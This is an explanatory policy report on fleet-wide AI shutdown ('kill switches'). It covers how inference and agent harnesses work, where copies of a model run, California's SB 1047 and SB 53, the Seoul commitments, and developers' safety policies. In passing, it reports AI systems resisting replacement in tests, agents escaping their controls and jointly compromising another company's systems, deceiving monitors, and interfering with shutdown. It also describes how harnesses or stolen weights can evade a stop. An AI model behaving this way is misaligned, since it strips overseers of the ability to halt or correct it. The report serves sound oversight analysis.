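# Fleet-wide shutdown of deployed AI systems: legal duties, company practice and engineering limits

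## What a fleet-wide shutdown has to stop

A fleet-wide shutdown stops every running copy of an AI model, including the agents that people have built on it. Refineries and chemical plants have long had safety systems that halt a process when conditions turn hazardous, and *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts by comparing AI kill switches to these systems. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required kill switches for AI. In 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced bills that would make AI developers keep the means to suspend or shut down their products, USA TODAY reported in September. On 18 September Newsom set up an expert panel and told it to consider a "kill switch" for advanced AI, according to The Indian Express' *What is a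 kill switch* (2026).

Unlike a refinery, which has one site and one operator, a widely used AI model runs in many data centres for several companies. Some copies may be on machines that its developer has never seen.

### From a question to a reply

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections between nodes in a neural network, which training adjusts to improve the network's outputs. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can do this without the developer's help or permission.

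When someone types a question into a chat window, the app sends the text to the developer's servers through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. A router picks a pool of servers that suits the request (very long documents may need their own pool), and a load balancer spreads the traffic. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), an account of bugs in the service behind the company's Claude models, describes this system in unusual detail. The models are too large for one chip, so Anthropic splits each model across tens of chips or more. The chips compute a probability for each possible next word, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The reply then goes back to the chat window.

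An instance is one running copy or session of a model. Counting copies and counting sessions can give different totals, because a single copy loaded on a set of chips can serve many people's sessions, but stopping the chips stops all of those sessions. Shutting down a plain chatbot requires little more than stopping its instances. The chatbot does nothing between questions, so if the developer refuses new requests, it stops as soon as the replies in progress are finished.

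### What an agent adds

An agent is a model joined to software, called the harness, that lets it take actions over many steps. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company builds such a system from a harness, a log of everything that has happened so far (the session) and a sandbox, a separate computing environment where code can run.

Suppose an agent is asked to repair the payment page of a web shop. The harness sends the task to the model, which replies with a request to open a file. The harness opens the file, adds the result to the log and sends the longer log back to the model. The model may then reply with an edit to the file, and after that with an instruction to run a test. The model's servers process each of these steps in the same way as a question typed into a chat window. Without inference, the harness has no further replies to act on, so in that sense an agent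 is as easy to stop as a chatbot, but difficulties arise outside this loop.

An agent keeps working while nobody is watching. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code. The median stretch of work without human intervention was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Those figures are almost a year old and cover one product. Anthropic could follow whole workflows in Claude Code because the harness is its own. For agents that customers build on its API, the researchers analysed single actions and could not reconstruct the longer sequences. A developer may therefore see an outside agent's requests but little of what the agent is doing overall.

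Some agents can start without a person launching them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, and on six of the business platforms an event such as a new email or a database change could start an agent. The researchers found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four agents that act autonomously, and on some business platforms customers could only stop all their agents at once. The researchers relied on public documents and did not test whether the stop controls worked.

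An agent also needs passwords or access tokens to do anything on outside systems. In Anthropic's earlier design, these sat in the same container as code the model had written, and an attacker who obtained them could have started new, unrestricted sessions and delegated work to those. The engineers moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach, many of them into a vault from which a separate proxy fetches them. This also gives whoever runs the vault another way to stop an agent. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product that works through credentials in this way. It lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). All of these are much smaller targets than a fleet.

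Agents are also easy to multiply. In Anthropic's hosted service, scaling up means starting more harnesses, each of which can control several sandboxes and pass them to another harness. If a harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. Customers want this recovery in normal operation, but a shutdown has to prevent it as well as kill the running processes. Even then, a script already running on a rented server or a payment already accepted by a bank can go ahead, because neither needs further inference.

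The harness can also change models. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA TODAY that if one company's model becomes unavailable, the harness can switch to a model from another company, or from abroad. A harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code, and he concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That conclusion is too strong, because a harness that can't reach any model does nothing. But nine of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined let users choose among model providers, so a developer can stop every instance of its own model while the task that caused the alarm continues on a competitor's.

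### Where a fleet runs

The fleet is all the running instances of one model, whoever operates them. They run in four kinds of place, and the developer's control over them differs in each.

The developer's own service is the simplest to shut down. The company controls the routers, the accounts, and either the servers or the contracts for them, so it can refuse every request. The servers can still differ in hardware and software. In 2025 Anthropic was running Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, each with its own software.

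Cloud companies also resell models from their own data centres. On 8 September 2026, Amazon's cloud division made OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generally available through its Bedrock service, where it runs on Amazon's inference engine (AWS, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Stopping a resold model requires the reseller's cooperation, or at least a mechanism the two companies have agreed on beforehand. According to Anthropic's bug report, the company began deploying a fix for misrouted requests on 4 September 2025 and completed it on its own platform and Google's cloud by 16 September and on Amazon's by 18 September. An emergency stop would surely be faster than a careful repair, but it would have to go through the same platforms. The developer may also know little about how customers are using the model it is stopping. Amazon offers two of OpenAI's cybersecurity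 models on terms under which nobody can access customers' prompts or outputs and customers need not share data with OpenAI.

A fleet-wide shutdown also has to stop models running on customers' own machines. In April, Google vice-president Sambi (2026) announced that customers could run the company's Gemini models in their own data centres, in either a connected form or an "air-gapped" one with no link to the outside. Google says it cannot remotely shut down the air-gapped system, DataCentreNews UK reported. This is a selling point for hospitals, ministries and power companies, which have reason to fear that a foreign supplier, or the supplier's government, might switch them off. Where a connection exists, a remote stop still depends on the customer not having tampered with the device, as Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out.

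Finally, some copies run outside any agreement with the developer. Many companies publish open weights, which anyone may download, and Bengio and colleagues write that such models "cannot be recalled once released". Users can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors it. A closed model can also escape the developer's control if someone steals its weights, or if an AI system obtains its own weights and copies them elsewhere. The developer cannot stop any of these copies by suspending an account or contacting a reseller.

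A promise to shut down "the model" may therefore cover only some of these places. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, limited "full shutdown" to what the developer controlled.

### Three uses of "kill switch"

USA TODAY uses the phrase as a catch-all for any guardrail that could prevent or interrupt unwanted actions by agents, from cutting a building's power to putting restraints in a chip. In arguments about law and company policy, it refers to three things that are worth distinguishing.

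Shutdown capability is the technical and organisational ability to stop a running model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require large developers to maintain it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, and it had stalled by late September. Lieu's draft would require developers to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down.

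People have also used "kill switch" for a promise not to build or release a dangerous model, such as the one AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. A company could keep that promise and still have no quick way to stop a model it has already released.

The phrase "fleet-wide shutdown" can also mean a government's power to order a stop. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone worldwide. The government had the authority to order a selective cutoff that the company had no technical means of carrying out.

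Drafters in the U.S. House of Representatives put the shutdown capability in one subsection and the Secretary of Homeland Security's authority to order its use in another. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* similarly distinguishes a company's means of stopping its own models from a government's means of stopping several companies at once. Its complaint that companies have no easy way to "pull the plug" is hard to square with what happened in June, at least for models that run on a developer's own service. The case for a switch across companies is harder to dismiss, because a harness can easily change suppliers. Public debate is often vaguer than either text. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that lawmakers who want kill switches have left unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

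### Stopping, pausing and deleting

Stopping a model leaves its weights intact, so an operator can load them again and run the same model. Deleting the weights ends the model only if everyone who holds a copy deletes it too.

Lawmakers and developers have so far leaned towards keeping a model's weights. Lieu's draft would require a company that received a stop order to preserve the weights and the records of the system's activity, which investigators would need to learn what had gone wrong. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic made this commitment partly for safety reasons, because some Claude models had taken harmful actions in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. However, preserved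 weights can be stolen or used to restart the model.

A pause is a stop that the operator expects to end, perhaps after a repair. A permanent withdrawal has no planned end, but the operator could still reverse it as long as the weights survive. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* records that the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 and kept its weights. Anthropic hopes to make past models public again at some point, according to its customer guide, *Model deprecations*.

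Customers can wait out a pause or use a fallback such as an older version of the model, but after a withdrawal they have to rebuild on something else. Agents raise a further problem when a pause ends, because a harness that resumes from its log will continue whatever task it was doing before, even if that task led to the stop.

### One switch for many copies

Most problems with agents call for a smaller response than a fleet-wide shutdown. If one customer's agent deletes the wrong files, the customer can end that session. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that officials look for the least disruptive measure that will halt an incident, and stopping a whole fleet is nearly the most disruptive. It makes sense when many instances fail together, which can happen because they run on the same weights and share the same flaws. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It could affect many agents,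 since nearly all those surveyed by Staufer and colleagues relied on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini.

But a failure of that kind also makes a shutdown harder, because instances that share a fault may act together. Axios reported that earlier in 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and jointly compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lieu's draft counts interference with a shutdown instruction among the incidents that would justify a government order, so the government might issue an order only after an earlier attempt to stop the model had failed. Developers also use AI to monitor AI, and a monitor from the same model family could share the fault it is supposed to catch.

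Stopping is also most disruptive then, since every customer loses the model at the same moment. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA TODAY that a company that shuts off even one data centre halts everything else running there and risks liability and angry customers. He thought it may never be rational for the company to use the switch unless it is also liable for failing to act. The central question about fleet-wide shutdown is therefore whether a switch for many copies can still be used when they all fail together, which is when people would most want it.

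## California's SB 1047 and its full-shutdown requirement

SB 1047 would have made shutdown capability a legal duty in California two years before members of Congress introduced their bills. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the legislative history in *California Senate Bill 1047*. Governor Newsom vetoed the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), on 29 September. Over those seven months, the bill's drafters changed their minds several times about which copies of a model a company could fairly be required to shut down.

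### Which models and companies

The bill applied to developers of "covered models", which were models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, could produce a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did that fine-tuning also took on the duties of a developer. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

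These thresholds were meant for models that did not exist yet. In its analysis of the bill for a hearing on 18 June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models at the time were at roughly a tenth of the main threshold.

The bill as introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had no cost test. It exempted a model from the shutdown duty if the developer could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, with a margin for safety. The Assembly committee removed this exemption in June, partly because developers would have had to judge a model before training it. After that, every developer of a covered model had to be able to shut it down, even if it thought the model was harmless.

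### The duty before training

Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". The capability therefore had to work during training as well as on the finished model. *Regulating the Future* (2024), a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes the duty as a means of stopping all operations of the models in a developer's control, including further training.

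The bill did not define "promptly", so a company that needed two days to stop its fleet could have argued that it complied. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that the bill did not prescribe a shutdown method. The bill also did not require a drill. It did require an annual independent audit from 2026, covering all of the developer's safety duties including this one, and an annual statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. An auditor might well have asked for a demonstration of the shutdown, but the bill did not require developers to give one.

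SB 1047 let each developer decide when it would carry out a full shutdown. The developer had to write a safety and security protocol that described "in detail the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown", and then follow the protocol as written. A company that ignored one of its own conditions when it arose would have broken the law. This gave companies a reason to choose narrow conditions, and only the general duty to take reasonable care limited that choice. The public might not have seen the conditions, because developers could redact the published protocol to protect trade secrets or public safety. The Attorney General could ask for the full version.

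The bill also required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. These included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and the theft or escape of its weights. An incident triggered a shutdown only if the company's own protocol required one.

The bill also required a developer shutting down a model to "take into account, as appropriate" the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, which it defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health in the state. This clause was missing from the draft of 3 July and had appeared by 22 August. It was weak because it applied at the moment of shutdown, when there is least time to find out which hospitals or utilities depend on a model, and did not require developers to keep a list of such customers, warn them or arrange a fallback. It also gave a company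 that preferred to keep its model running a defensible reason to delay.

Enforcement was even weaker against a company that had no way to shut down its models. Late amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring organisations. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that had just crossed the bill's threshold. Before any harm, the Attorney General could only ask a court for an injunction or a declaration.

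The August amendments also weakened the state's emergency powers. Under the spring version, a court could order a full shutdown, or even the deletion of a model and its weights, in response to harm or an imminent risk. The amendments removed both remedies from the list. A judge could still have granted an injunction under the general rules, or other relief that seemed appropriate, but no official could have ordered a shutdown without going to court.

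### A second switch at the data centre

SB 1047 put a separate duty on companies that operate large computing clusters. It covered clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second and very fast connections between their machines. At full theoretical speed, the smallest such cluster would need 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to check who the customer was and what it intended to do. It also had to be able to promptly shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control". In the spring version, the shutdown duty applied only "in the event of an emergency", but the Assembly committee dropped those words.

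The operator's switch applied to machines, regardless of who had trained the model running on them, so it could in principle have stopped a copy that the original developer could not reach. However, it covered only customers using computing power on the scale of a frontier training run, and running a model takes far less than training one. The penalties were also small for companies of this size, starting at $50,000 for a first violation.

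### From every copy to the developer's own copies

The definition of "full shutdown" went through four main versions.

| Text | What had to stop | Whose copies |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | The model, with all copies and derivatives | Copies on machines held or controlled by "a person" |
| 5 June | The same | Copies held by the original developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for some licences |
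| 3 July | "Any of" training, the model and its derivatives | Derivatives only if the developer controlled them; no such limit for the model |
| 22 August and final | "All of" training, the model and its derivatives | Model and derivatives only if the developer controlled them |

The February definition could be read as covering copies on anybody's machines, since "a person" could be any individual or company. The Senate Judiciary Committee encouraged that reading in its analysis for a hearing on 2 April, where it described the duty as a "kill switch" for all copies and derivatives on all computers and storage devices, without mentioning who held them.

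The California Legislature's draft of 5 June named the original developer and the cluster operator instead. It also excluded models used under a licence that the licensor had neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately. This seems to have been an indirect description of an open licence, which anyone can accept by downloading the file. But it also came close to describing the standard terms of a hosted service, whose customers were supposed to lose access in a shutdown.

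The Assembly committee replaced all this with a list of three items. The California Legislature's draft of 3 July defined a full shutdown as stopping "any of" them, so a company might have claimed to comply even if it could halt only a training run. The second item was "a covered model", with no mention of whether the company controlled it. The bill classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, which probably protected a company that had published its weights, but a cautious lawyer would not have relied on that. The California Legislature's draft of 22 August fixed both problems, and the wording then stayed the same until the veto.

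The scope of the shutdown requirement now depended mostly on the phrase "controlled by a developer", which the bill did not define. The earlier drafts had expressly included computers "remotely provided by agreement", meaning rented servers, but the final text left this out. A developer that runs its own model on rented servers presumably controls that model. It is much less clear who controls a model that a cloud company resells from its own data centres.

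Until July, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if its fine-tuning had used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Calvin explained that Wiener added the $10 million threshold in August so that people doing modest fine-tuning would not become "developers". The drafters put the same phrase into the definition of a derivative. Read literally, this meant that a copy fine-tuned for $10 million or less was no longer a derivative, and most customers' projects presumably cost less than that. This looks like a drafting mistake. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* still describes a derivative as any copy or modified version, and the bill required courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes. A court could also have held that a fine-tuned copy was still a covered model, since more than 10^26 operations had gone into training it.

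### Can a developer be told to recall published weights?

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, argued that it would make it harder for developers to release models openly, because they would have to build in shutdown capabilities and might be liable for uses they could not control. It found the 5 June exclusion both hard to interpret and insufficient. The objection about open release has a sound factual basis, since developers cannot recall model weights once they have released them.

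The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered with its amendment, which let developers build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model rather than the model itself. It also excluded derivatives outside a developer's control from the shutdown requirement. The committee assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a later document from the sponsors' side, states that once a developer has released a model's weights, it does not control the copies that other people use and so has no duty to shut them down.

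This answers the charge that the bill demanded the impossible, at least from August, but only by leaving other people's copies out of the requirement. If a published model turned out to be dangerous, its developer could have complied fully by switching off its own servers while everyone else's copies kept running. Supporters of the bill could fairly say that no wording would have stopped those copies from running.

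The Chamber's complaint about liability is harder to answer. The final text still prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The ban covered even derivatives the developer did not control. A company that published weights would therefore have had to make its whole safety case before release, because it could not withdraw the weights afterward.

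The committee doubted whether developers could do this. The bill made them responsible for fine-tuned versions that used up to nearly a third of the original training compute, yet OpenAI had stated that 50 to 100 examples could begin to change a model's behaviour. The committee estimated that those examples would amount to around 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). Leaked and possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens. On those figures, a customer could alter a model with about one part in 65 million of the original data. The August amendments reduced the problem by requiring reasonable care instead of "reasonable assurance", and by excluding harms that the developer's own actions had not caused or materially enabled. They left developers of open models with more to worry about than developers of hosted ones, which seems right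 to me only if irreversible releases deserve more caution.

### Three copies under the final text

A developer that offered a model only through its own service would have controlled every instance, so it would have needed the means to stop them all, along with any further training. The bill also counted a copy "combined with other software" as a derivative, so the duty would have covered agents that the company ran in its own harness. A shutdown would also have cut off inference for agents that customers had built around the model, but the duty did not cover the customers' harnesses. If a cloud company also resold the model, it was unclear whether "controlled" covered the resold instances.

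Suppose next that a bank pays $200,000 to fine-tune the model on its own documents. If the fine-tuned model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can shut it down, and the bill almost certainly required it to be able to, despite the drafting error in the definition of derivatives. If the developer has handed over the weights and the bank runs them in its own data centre, the developer probably no longer controls that copy. The bank has no shutdown duty either, because it spent far too little to count as a developer. A bank that spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model and taken on all of a developer's duties, including having a way to shut the model down before it started fine-tuning.

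The bill counted a copy downloaded from a public website as a derivative. The developer did not control that copy, and the person who downloaded it was not a developer, so the bill did not require anyone to be able to stop it unless the downloader rented enough computing power to trigger the cluster operator's duty. The same was true of stolen weights, although the bill required developers to protect against theft.

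SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down the copies they were already best placed to stop. This would still have been useful, because a company can control its servers without having a tested procedure for shutting them all down.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but his stated reasons had little to do with these issues. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which he warned could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He agreed that California needed safety protocols and enforceable consequences, but wanted them based on evidence about what AI systems can do. Industry groups had similarly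 told the Senate committee in April that equating size with risk made the bill both too broad and too narrow.

Governor Newsom did not argue in his veto message that a full shutdown was unworkable or too disruptive. The veto is therefore weak evidence against a shutdown duty itself, although commentators often remember SB 1047 as the "kill switch" bill.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, mainly recommended measures to give governments and the public better information, including transparency about safety practices, outside evaluation of models, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting adverse events. It also advised against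 relying on training compute alone to decide which companies to regulate. It did not recommend requiring companies to be able to shut models down.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, largely followed this approach, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law, called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaces the $100 million training cost with a test of company size, placing its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

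Those companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. It omits SB 1047's compulsory audits, duties on cluster operators and ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

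The enacted text does not require developers to build or maintain a shutdown capability, or to state when they would use one. The closest provision requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A company that includes shutdown in that description must follow what it has written or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It may also leave shutdown out, or remove it later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. California did not take up the kill switch again until Newsom's panel of September 2026 and the recommendations that followed in November.

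## The Seoul commitments and developers' own policies

SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework wrote into law what many AI companies had already promised to do. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI, China's Zhipu.ai and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute among them. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

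### The sentence behind the headlines

Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it would measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The fourth of the eight commitments ends with a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot apply mitigations that keep the risks below thresholds set in advance.

Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, reported this for Fortune on the same day, under a headline that also mentioned "Terminator-style risks". The article described the policy more exactly than the headline did, as halting the development of advanced models that passed certain risk thresholds. Sloan also noted that the agreement had no legal weight and did not define the thresholds.

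The Seoul sentence restricts a company's decisions to build or release a model, whereas a kill switch stops a model that is already running. The full text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains nothing about withdrawing a model that customers are already using. It does not require companies to have a shutdown capability, which SB 1047 would have required, and it sets no time limit for stopping.

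The commitments can be read more generously. A company that keeps offering a model is arguably still deploying it, and the signatories promised to assess risks throughout a model's life and to keep checking that their mitigations were adequate. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio seems to have read the text this way. In the UK government's press release, he welcomed the companies' commitments to "halt their models" if the models present extreme risks, until the companies can make them safe.

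Suppose a company releases a model in March because its tests put the model below every threshold, and in June outside researchers find a way to get dangerous results from it. Under the Seoul commitments, the company should follow the process it wrote for such a case. If that process calls for improving the filters while the model keeps running, the company can do that and still meet its commitment, at least as long as it believes better filters will be enough.

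### Who judges each step

Under the Seoul commitments, a company first sets thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless mitigated, and explains how it chose them. It then tests its models to see how close they are to those thresholds. If a model reaches one, the company adds mitigations, such as changing the model's behaviour or guarding its weights more closely, and estimates the risk that remains. It goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk to be below the threshold.

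The company makes all of these judgments itself. It should take advice on the thresholds from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, and consider the results of outside tests where appropriate. Under the last commitment, it must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its compliance.

The text also sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise and creates no body to hear complaints. It relies on internal accountability and publicity. Companies may withhold details that are commercially sensitive or that would increase risk if published. They may also change their approach to any of the eight commitments if they publish the change and their reasons.

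OpenAI went through this sequence with its Astra model in the summer of 2026. The company's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

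OpenAI did slow down between those two dates. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company also tightened the isolation and monitoring of its research systems. By 8 September, 32 days after OpenAI's first warning, Amazon was selling GPT-6 Astra to its cloud customers.

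Reaching the framework's highest threshold therefore delayed the model's release and changed its conditions, but did not prevent it. This is how the sequence is supposed to work, since a company has to stop only if mitigation fails, and OpenAI judged that it had not failed. The weakness is that OpenAI was still deciding what the threshold required when its model reached it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical essay on the 2025 version, had pointed out that the framework did not yet specify the responses to Critical thresholds. OpenAI wrote in its August post that it needed an approach beyond the current framework.

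### How many companies wrote the promise down

The signatories were supposed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in France in early 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research non-profit METR, compares the published policies. The version last updated in December 2025 lists twelve, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. It lists none from IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai.

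Nine of the twelve policies contained conditions for halting plans to deploy a model, and eight contained conditions for halting its development. The Seoul sentence covers both deployment and development. By METR's count, only six of the sixteen original signatories had a policy with both kinds of condition: Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for deployment only, and Cohere had neither.

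METR sorted the policies' contents under nine headings, including thresholds, protection of weights, testing and accountability. None of the headings covers drills, duties towards customers, or the withdrawal of a model already in use. METR chose elements that many policies share, so an individual policy could still cover these subjects, as Anthropic's did.

### Anthropic's promise to "de-deploy"

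Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, 14 May 2025) set out what Anthropic would do if a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than the company could provide at once. Anthropic would "act promptly" to reduce the risk, first through interim measures such as blocking some of the model's answers or passing certain subjects to a less capable model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve these. If the measures were not enough, the company promised to "de-deploy the model" and replace it with one below the threshold for stronger safeguards until the company could meet the required standard.

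This is close to a graduated response, with a fallback for customers at the most severe step. The same version committed Anthropic to writing emergency procedures, including one for restricting access to a deployed model after a severe security failure, and to running exercises to make sure the company was ready. It did not specify a number of hours for any of this. It mentioned customers only in a footnote, where the company promised to choose whichever sufficiently safe interim measure changed their experience least.

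Anthropic also promised to delete a model's weights if it could not protect them well enough and no interim measure would do. It is hard to see how the company could have kept both this promise and its later commitment to preserve the weights of its released models.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, no longer contains any of these provisions. It does not cover withdrawing a deployed model, exercises, how fast the company would have to act or what it would owe its customers. The closest provision is a statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision on deployment. They must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, and they need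 the approval of both if their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

Neither version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy adequately covers copies of a model on other companies' servers. The old version required Anthropic to document how a model would meet the safeguards in a partner's environment. Under the current version, the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships. Neither provision mentions a way to make the partner stop running the model.

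### OpenAI and the other signatories

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. In passages that METR quotes, the company commits not to deploy a model with High capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and to apply safeguards to models with Critical capabilities even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's management makes the decisions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The company can reopen an earlier safety assessment when it gets new data, which would be the natural first step towards withdrawing a model.

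OpenAI's firmest published time limits are outside the framework and apply to its research. Under the rules of August 2026, monitoring software pages safety, security and research staff when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the usual burden of proof. In November the company introduced a system that can halt a research job within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reported OpenAI's statement that its customer-facing service already had separate means of taking down a model, but did not say how long they take.

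The table compares the policies. A dash means that METR and The Decoder do not cover a point, though the policy itself may.

| Policy and version | Stopping or withdrawing a model | Who decides | Time limit | Drill | Duty to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025, since replaced) | Withdraw a deployed model and replace it, if interim measures fail | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Promptly" | Exercises for emergencies | None, beyond choosing the least disruptive interim measure |
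| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | Silent on withdrawal; a pause in deployment is possible | The same two officials, in some cases with the board and the trust | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | No release until risks are low enough; assessments can be reopened | Management, on the advisory group's recommendation | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 (as of December 2025) | Conditions for halting development and deployment plans | – | – | – | – |
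| Meta (as of December 2025) | The same; development stops if a critical risk cannot be mitigated | – | – | – | – |
| Microsoft (as of December 2025) | Conditions for halting development and deployment plans | – | – | – | – |
| Amazon (as of December 2025) | Conditions for halting deployment plans only | – | – | – | – |

Meta differs from the others because it has released open weights, including those of its Llama 3 model. Nobody can recall published weights, so Meta can enforce only the decision it makes before release, and the Seoul sentence requires about as much as anyone could deliver. Anthropic warned in its 2025 policy that passing the required attack tests might be "difficult or impossible" for a model with public weights, because users could easily train the safeguards away.

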